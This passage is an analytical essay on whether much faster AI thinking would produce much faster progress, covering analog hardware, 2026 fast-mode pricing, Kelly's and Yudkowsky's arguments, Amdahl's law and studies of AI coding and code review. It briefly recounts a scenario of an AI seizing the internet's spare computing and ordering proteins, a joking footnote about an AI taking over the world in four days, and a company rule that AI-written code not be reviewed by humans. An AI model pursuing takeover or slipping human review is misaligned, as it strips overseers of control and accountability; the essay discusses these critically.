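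The device is a resistor a few billionths of a metre in size, and its conductance represents the weight of one connection. A voltage pushes protons through a thin layer of glass into a channel, which conducts better the more protons it holds. Ju Li, one of the senior researchers, explained that nerve signals use only about 0.1 volts because a higher voltage would break down water. The glass withstands up to 10 volts, which produces a field strong enough to move the protons within nanoseconds.

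Those nanoseconds are the time it takes to change a weight. A trained model normally keeps its weights fixed while it answers questions, so the measurement matters mostly for training. The comparison with biology also pairs two different events, a weight change and a spike. A spike lasts about a millisecond, but a lasting change in the strength of a synapse usually takes seconds to hours. The ratio could be a million if the spike is the right match, or many times more if the synaptic change is, but neither ratio measures how much faster a machine would think.

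Zewe reports that the resistor survives millions of changes. At one change per nanosecond, five million changes would take five milliseconds, so a machine running continuously at full speed would need to survive many more. The team had also not yet connected the devices into large arrays or built those into a system. A few months earlier, when Murat Onen, who led the work, presented his thesis, MIT (2022) said that practical analog processors lacked both suitable devices and algorithms that could tolerate imperfect devices. The new resistor mainly addressed the lack of suitable devices.

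An array of such resistors could do all of a layer's multiplications at once, in the place where it stores the weights, so a larger layer would take no longer and the weights would not have to move. But the rest of the system would then limit the speed. Suppose the multiplications in each layer take one nanosecond, and converting the signals and sending them to the next layer takes a microsecond. A pass through 100 layers takes about 100 microseconds, which allows 10,000 tokens per second, or 2,300 times the speed of speech. Resistors a thousand times faster would raise the speed by only 0.1 percent.

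Heidelberg's 384-neuron chip is stronger evidence for very fast machines than the speed of any single component, because it runs a whole network at high speed, though larger networks need longer wires.

### Why faster tokens cost more

The owner of an ordinary chip can already trade efficiency for speed. An A100 could reach 1,100 tokens per second, 255 times the speed of speech, by running the smallest possible multiplications. But most of the chip would be idle, and a single customer would have to pay for all of it.

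Providers therefore put many users on the same machine. Each forward pass has a fixed cost, mainly for reading the weights and starting the work, and a smaller cost for each user. Suppose a machine costs $72 per hour, or two cents per second, and a pass takes 4 milliseconds plus 0.04 milliseconds per user:

| Users sharing the machine | Time per pass | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
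|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 ms | 50 | $1.00 |
| 100 | 8 ms | 125 | $1.60 |
| 25 | 5 ms | 200 | $4.00 |
| 1 | 4.04 ms | 248 | $81 |

In this invented example, the first 2.5-fold gain in speed raises the cost by 60 percent, while going from 200 to 248 tokens per second multiplies the cost by 20. No customer can buy more than 250 tokens per second at any price, because the fixed overhead alone takes 4 milliseconds per token. A faster service needs different hardware, as OpenAI's Ultrafast mode does.

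Prices in 2026 follow a similar pattern. In February, Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that cost six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed (Willison, 2026). By June, Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for the fast mode of the newer Opus 4.8, a third of the $150 for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol, introduced in July, offered up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price. The table gives prices per million output tokens.

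| Service | Standard price | Price for speed | Price ratio | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast, February 2026 | $25 | $150 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast, November 2026 | $40 | $80 | 2 | up to 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, fast | $50 | $100 | 2 | about 1.9, measured |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | $50 | $300 | 6 | up to 14 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast, from March 2027 | $40 | $240 | 6 | up to 14 for GPT-5.6 Sol |

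The Astra prices come from OpenAI's November price list, *Flagship models*. Ultrafast on GPT-6.2 Astra costs three times the standard price until the end of February 2027, then six times. The standard price of Claude Fable 5.2 comes from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and the fast price comes from Anthropic. The measured ratio for Astra is the median of 84 tokens per second on Vercel's traffic divided by the 45 that Artificial Analysis found for the standard service.

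Hanson expected a given piece of thinking by a copied brain to cost about the same at any speed within a wide range. But with language models so far, the same token has cost buyers two to six times as much when it arrives sooner. Prices also reflect scarce capacity and what buyers will pay, so they are only a rough guide to what speed costs the provider.

### Faster copies or more copies

At 2026 prices, a buyer with several independent tasks gets more for the money from extra copies than from extra speed. Artificial Analysis' average task for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort takes about 52,000 output tokens, which the model writes in 19 minutes at standard speed. Counting only output tokens, that costs $2.60 at the standard price, $5.20 in fast mode and $15.60 in Ultrafast. Six standard copies could finish six tasks in 19 minutes for $15.60. One Ultrafast stream, if it reached 14 times the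 standard speed, would finish them in about 8 minutes for $94.

Faster output is worth more when someone is waiting for it. If Ultrafast cuts the 19 minutes to 1.4, it saves about 18 minutes for an extra $13, which is worthwhile for anyone who values their waiting time at more than $44 an hour. Fast mode, at the measured 84 tokens per second, saves 9 minutes for $2.60, so it breaks even at about $17 an hour. A programmer who starts a long task and works on something else meanwhile gains little from either.

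The providers' advice and discounts are consistent with this arithmetic. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and quick changes to code, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks and batch work. Company accounts can't use fast mode until an owner enables it. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the mode speeds up writing but doesn't shorten the wait before the first token, so short answers benefit less. OpenAI charges 30 percent less than its standard price for requests that can wait up to two hours, and 40 percent less for those that can wait up to eight hours.

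Sumner made the same choice when porting Bun, getting most of the speed from parallel copies. Many other jobs divide as easily, such as answering customers' questions or summarising documents, and a provider earns more by serving many of them at an acceptable speed than by serving a few extremely fast. This is indirect evidence of what buyers prefer. Capacity also limits the choice, since OpenAI opened Ultrafast to only a small group at first and planned to admit more customers as capacity grew.

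Demand for speed seems to be growing as models become more useful. OpenAI's early customers for Ultrafast included the trading firm Jane Street, and OpenAI's engineers use the mode to diagnose failures while a system is down. Its researchers say that experiments they used to run overnight can now go through several rounds in a working day. Within 2026, the price of a 2.5-fold speedup fell from six times the standard rate to twice. A 14-fold speedup is still far below the thousands-fold speedups promised for wired chips, and companies would have to commit to one model long enough to recoup the cost of those chips.

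## Whether a much faster mind would get results much faster

Bostrom's example of a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day concerns only thinking. In his least-case argument of 1998, Yudkowsky went further and treated a million years of thinking as worth about as much as a million years of progress. That claim needs its own support, because progress also takes experiments, construction and the cooperation of other people.

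### Kelly's objection

A well-known criticism of this step is *Thinkism*, a 2008 post by Kevin Kelly, founding executive editor of Wired, on his blog The Technium. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was answering a scenario in which a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, then takes a few more hours to work out how proteins fold. It emails orders to laboratories that make proteins, and two days later it has the parts for a molecular machine. Kelly expected little to happen the day after such an AI appeared.

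Most of Kelly's reasons for doubting that a much faster mind would get results much faster come from biology. Experiments on living things take days, months or years because cells grow and age at their own pace. No amount of reading would reveal how a cell ages if nobody has collected the necessary data. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer can simulate a cell faster than the cell lives, but someone then has to check the simulation against real cells, which can only happen at the cells' pace. Kelly accepted that a very capable AI would ask questions no human would ask and would speed up science, but he did not estimate by how much.

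### Yudkowsky on returns to speed

In the technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks what faster thinking would be worth. He argues that the main difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first is time. He defines this economic resource as the ability of events to happen one after another, or "serial causal depth". For example, nobody could invent the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. Intel has not hired twice as many researchers to produce new generations of chips twice as fast, which suggests that its next discoveries depend on the ones it is making now.

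Computers have great serial depth, meaning they can perform many steps one after another. If people had talked nonstop for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, they would have made about a trillion remarks. A 2013 processor performed about a hundred times as many steps in one day.

However, the comparison between centuries does not show what faster thinking alone would achieve, because people spent those thousand years mining, building, sailing and waiting for results as well as thinking. A fast mind would get only the thousand years of thinking.

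The same problem affects Yudkowsky's observation that science gains more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. He judges that progress from 1970 to 2010 was not much faster than from 1930 to 1970, although there were far more scientists. Faster thinkers would help a great deal if new ideas have to wait for earlier ideas, but much less if they have to wait for instruments and results. Yudkowsky mostly blames the way people organise science.

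He takes the problem of slow instruments seriously. Progress in high-energy physics depends on particle accelerators, which are expensive and take years to build. If every astronomer thought twice as fast, he writes, they would only be twice as frustrated about the shortage of telescope time. Theoretical mathematics, by contrast, is limited almost entirely by how fast mathematicians think.

Yudkowsky thinks most fields are limited by thinking, and cites as evidence that most laboratories close overnight. If instruments were the limit, researchers would keep them in use, as astronomers do. This is good evidence that thinking limits research at human speed, but it supports only a small speedup. A laboratory that runs its instruments eight hours a day could use them three times as much, and one that runs them for one hour could use them 24 times as much. After that, faster researchers would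 have to wait for the instruments. Some experiments, such as growing cell cultures, also continue overnight.

Yudkowsky next argues that people would build faster instruments once they had a reason to. As long as human brains set the pace, a quicker robot arm is worth little, but if instruments became the main delay, investors would fund faster ones. He concedes that building instruments takes longer than rewriting a program. He compares this delay to the delayed neutrons in Fermi's reactor, the same neutrons that weaken the comparison in his 2008 chapter.

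He also points out that a fast mind would begin with the tools and data of a modern civilisation, including laboratories that make proteins to order. He suggests imagining a civilisation locked in a box with a slow internet connection, drawing every possible inference from each observation and looking for the quickest route to better tools. Such a mind might experience a long wait that would look short from outside. In a joking footnote, an AI that took over the world in four days complains that it had to wait 20,000 years of its own time for its proteins, which implies a speedup of about 1.8 million times.

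As an example of how thought could quickly lead to tools, Yudkowsky argued that if a mind could predict the shapes of proteins by thinking alone, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. In 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most of the proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. This supports Yudkowsky, because the program made its predictions by computation. But it had learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over roughly half a century, and six years later nobody has built molecular nanotechnology. Both facts support Kelly. AlphaFold 2 is a specialised program, so it is only a weak test of what a general and much faster mind could do with the same predictions.

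At seventeen, Yudkowsky expected faster hardware to be a key factor in an AI's growth. By 2013 he no longer did, and he expected most of the gain to come from better algorithms. He still thought extremely fast thinking was likely to arrive at some point.

### Amdahl's law

How much a fast mind would speed up a project depends on how much of the project is thinking. Amdahl's law gives the relationship. It is named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer helps only with the part of a program that can run in parallel. If a share p of a project's original time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

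speedup of the whole project = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose a project takes ten months, with nine spent on thinking and one on experiments. If thinking becomes a million times faster, the nine months shrink to 24 seconds. The experiments still take a month, so the project finishes about ten times faster.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking a million times faster |
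|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

If thinking takes up 90 percent of a project, thinking ten times faster makes the whole project about five times faster, and thinking a million times faster makes it about ten times faster. For million-fold faster thought to make a project half a million times faster, everything other than thinking can take up only a millionth of the original time, which is about 32 seconds of a one-year project.

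*Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes from a reading group on Bostrom's book, gives an example of Amdahl's law without naming it. If Google's staff spend 0.5 percent of their working time searching, a search engine that is 10 percent faster saves them only about 0.05 percent of their time. By Amdahl's formula, even instant searches would make them only half a percent faster.

### Choosing methods that need less waiting

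Amdahl's formula assumes that the steps of a project stay the same, but a fast mind could reorganise them. Testing a hundred chemical compounds one at a time, at a week each, takes almost two years. Testing them all at once takes a week, if there is enough equipment. A researcher usually tests them in sequence because each result suggests what to try next. A fast mind could plan for every likely result beforehand and run the tests together, although it would need more equipment and many of the tests would be wasted.

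A much faster mind could also avoid slow methods. Evolution takes millions of years to redesign a wing, but human engineers built flying machines heavier than any bird much sooner because they used methods that evolution does not have. Similarly, people who expect AI to speed up its own development argue that a fast AI researcher would test its ideas on small models that train quickly. Sceptics answer that such tests would improve some parts of a leading model and miss others. They also doubt that early versions of such AIs could plan well enough to work around their own weaknesses.

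A medical trial that counts deaths may take five years, while one that measures a warning sign in the blood or heartbeat may take weeks, but the quicker method can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predict sudden death. In 1989, a trial that counted deaths found that patients on two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo. A better theory of the heart might have predicted this, but doctors learned it by waiting for the trial's results.

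### Faster coding and finished software

Software is a good place to look for such delays because it doesn't require experiments with cells or colliders, and AI already writes much of the code. Two 2026 studies measured how much of the extra code reached users.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, since a developer from the same year might have been using AI privately. They covered three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types, some agents edit files while a person watches, and others work alone until a task is finished. Adopting all three had the following effects:

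| What a developer produces | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

After developers adopted AI coding tools, their commits rose by 180 percent and their releases by 30 percent. They chose when to adopt a tool, and may have done so because they were about to start a busy period. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two coding tools that do not use AI, and found very small effects.

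They explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage below with human effort, such as checking and planning. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. Above one, extra code can largely make up for a lack of human effort. Close to zero, neither is much use without the other. Their estimate is 0.25, based on the autocomplete results. With an elasticity σ below one, output at the next stage cannot rise by more than a factor of

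(1 − θ)^(σ / (σ − 1))

however much code arrives from below. Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the stage below produces 1 percent more. Their estimate of θ is 0.75, so the limit is 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. Four more stages separate files from releases, and by the same model only about 9 percent of extra releases would be left at the end. Autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines, raised releases by 10 percent in practice. A machine that wrote lines infinitely fast and did nothing else would therefore add almost no more releases than autocomplete already did.

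Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised, and its limit is not permanent. Agents that could also prepare commits and pull requests raised the number of pull requests well above what the model predicted for a tool that only writes lines of code. Each generation of tools took over more stages, and the delay moved to later stages.

The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the number of ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months, a rough measure of use, did not rise. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent. The extra apps may be worse, or users may not have time to discover them. If users lack the time, faster programming would not increase use.

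The other study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Part of that increase came from changes across the whole company. The main estimate, which compares each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same month, is a factor of 1.46.

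By then the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as written by AI. If writing code had become instant and the rest of the work had stayed the same, a doubling of output would imply that writing code used to take about half of the developers' time. This estimate is crude because developers still had to instruct the AI and pull requests also grew longer.

Much of the delay moved to code review, in which another person checks a change before it joins the product. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company kept up by having people review a smaller share of pull requests, which fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share with automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. AI-written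 pull requests also took about 20 percent longer than others of similar size to get from the first human review to merging.

### Tools used by people and machines working alone

In both studies, people did much of the slow work. An autonomous AI could check, fix and release its own code, and the limits in Demirer and colleagues' model disappear if no stage needs a person. Neither study shows how fast such a system would be. They also did not isolate the effect of speed, because the newer tools were more capable as well as faster.

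Some companies are already removing people from code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes a rule that StrongDM, a software company, gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The paper describes a dispute between people who see human review as the obstacle to the promised gains and people who think a human must remain accountable at every step. If the second view prevails, the delay would continue by choice, even if AI could do the review well.

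The effects of removing human review are still hard to measure. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise as human review declined. But that measure does not capture unnoticed faults or code that will be hard to maintain.

The port of Bun came closer to autonomous work because copies of Claude reviewed one another's code, but the final security review and repairs still needed people.

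Software is also an easy case for a fast mind, because a test usually takes minutes and costs little. Kelly's examples were living cells and particle colliders, where most of the waiting would remain even without any human reviewers.
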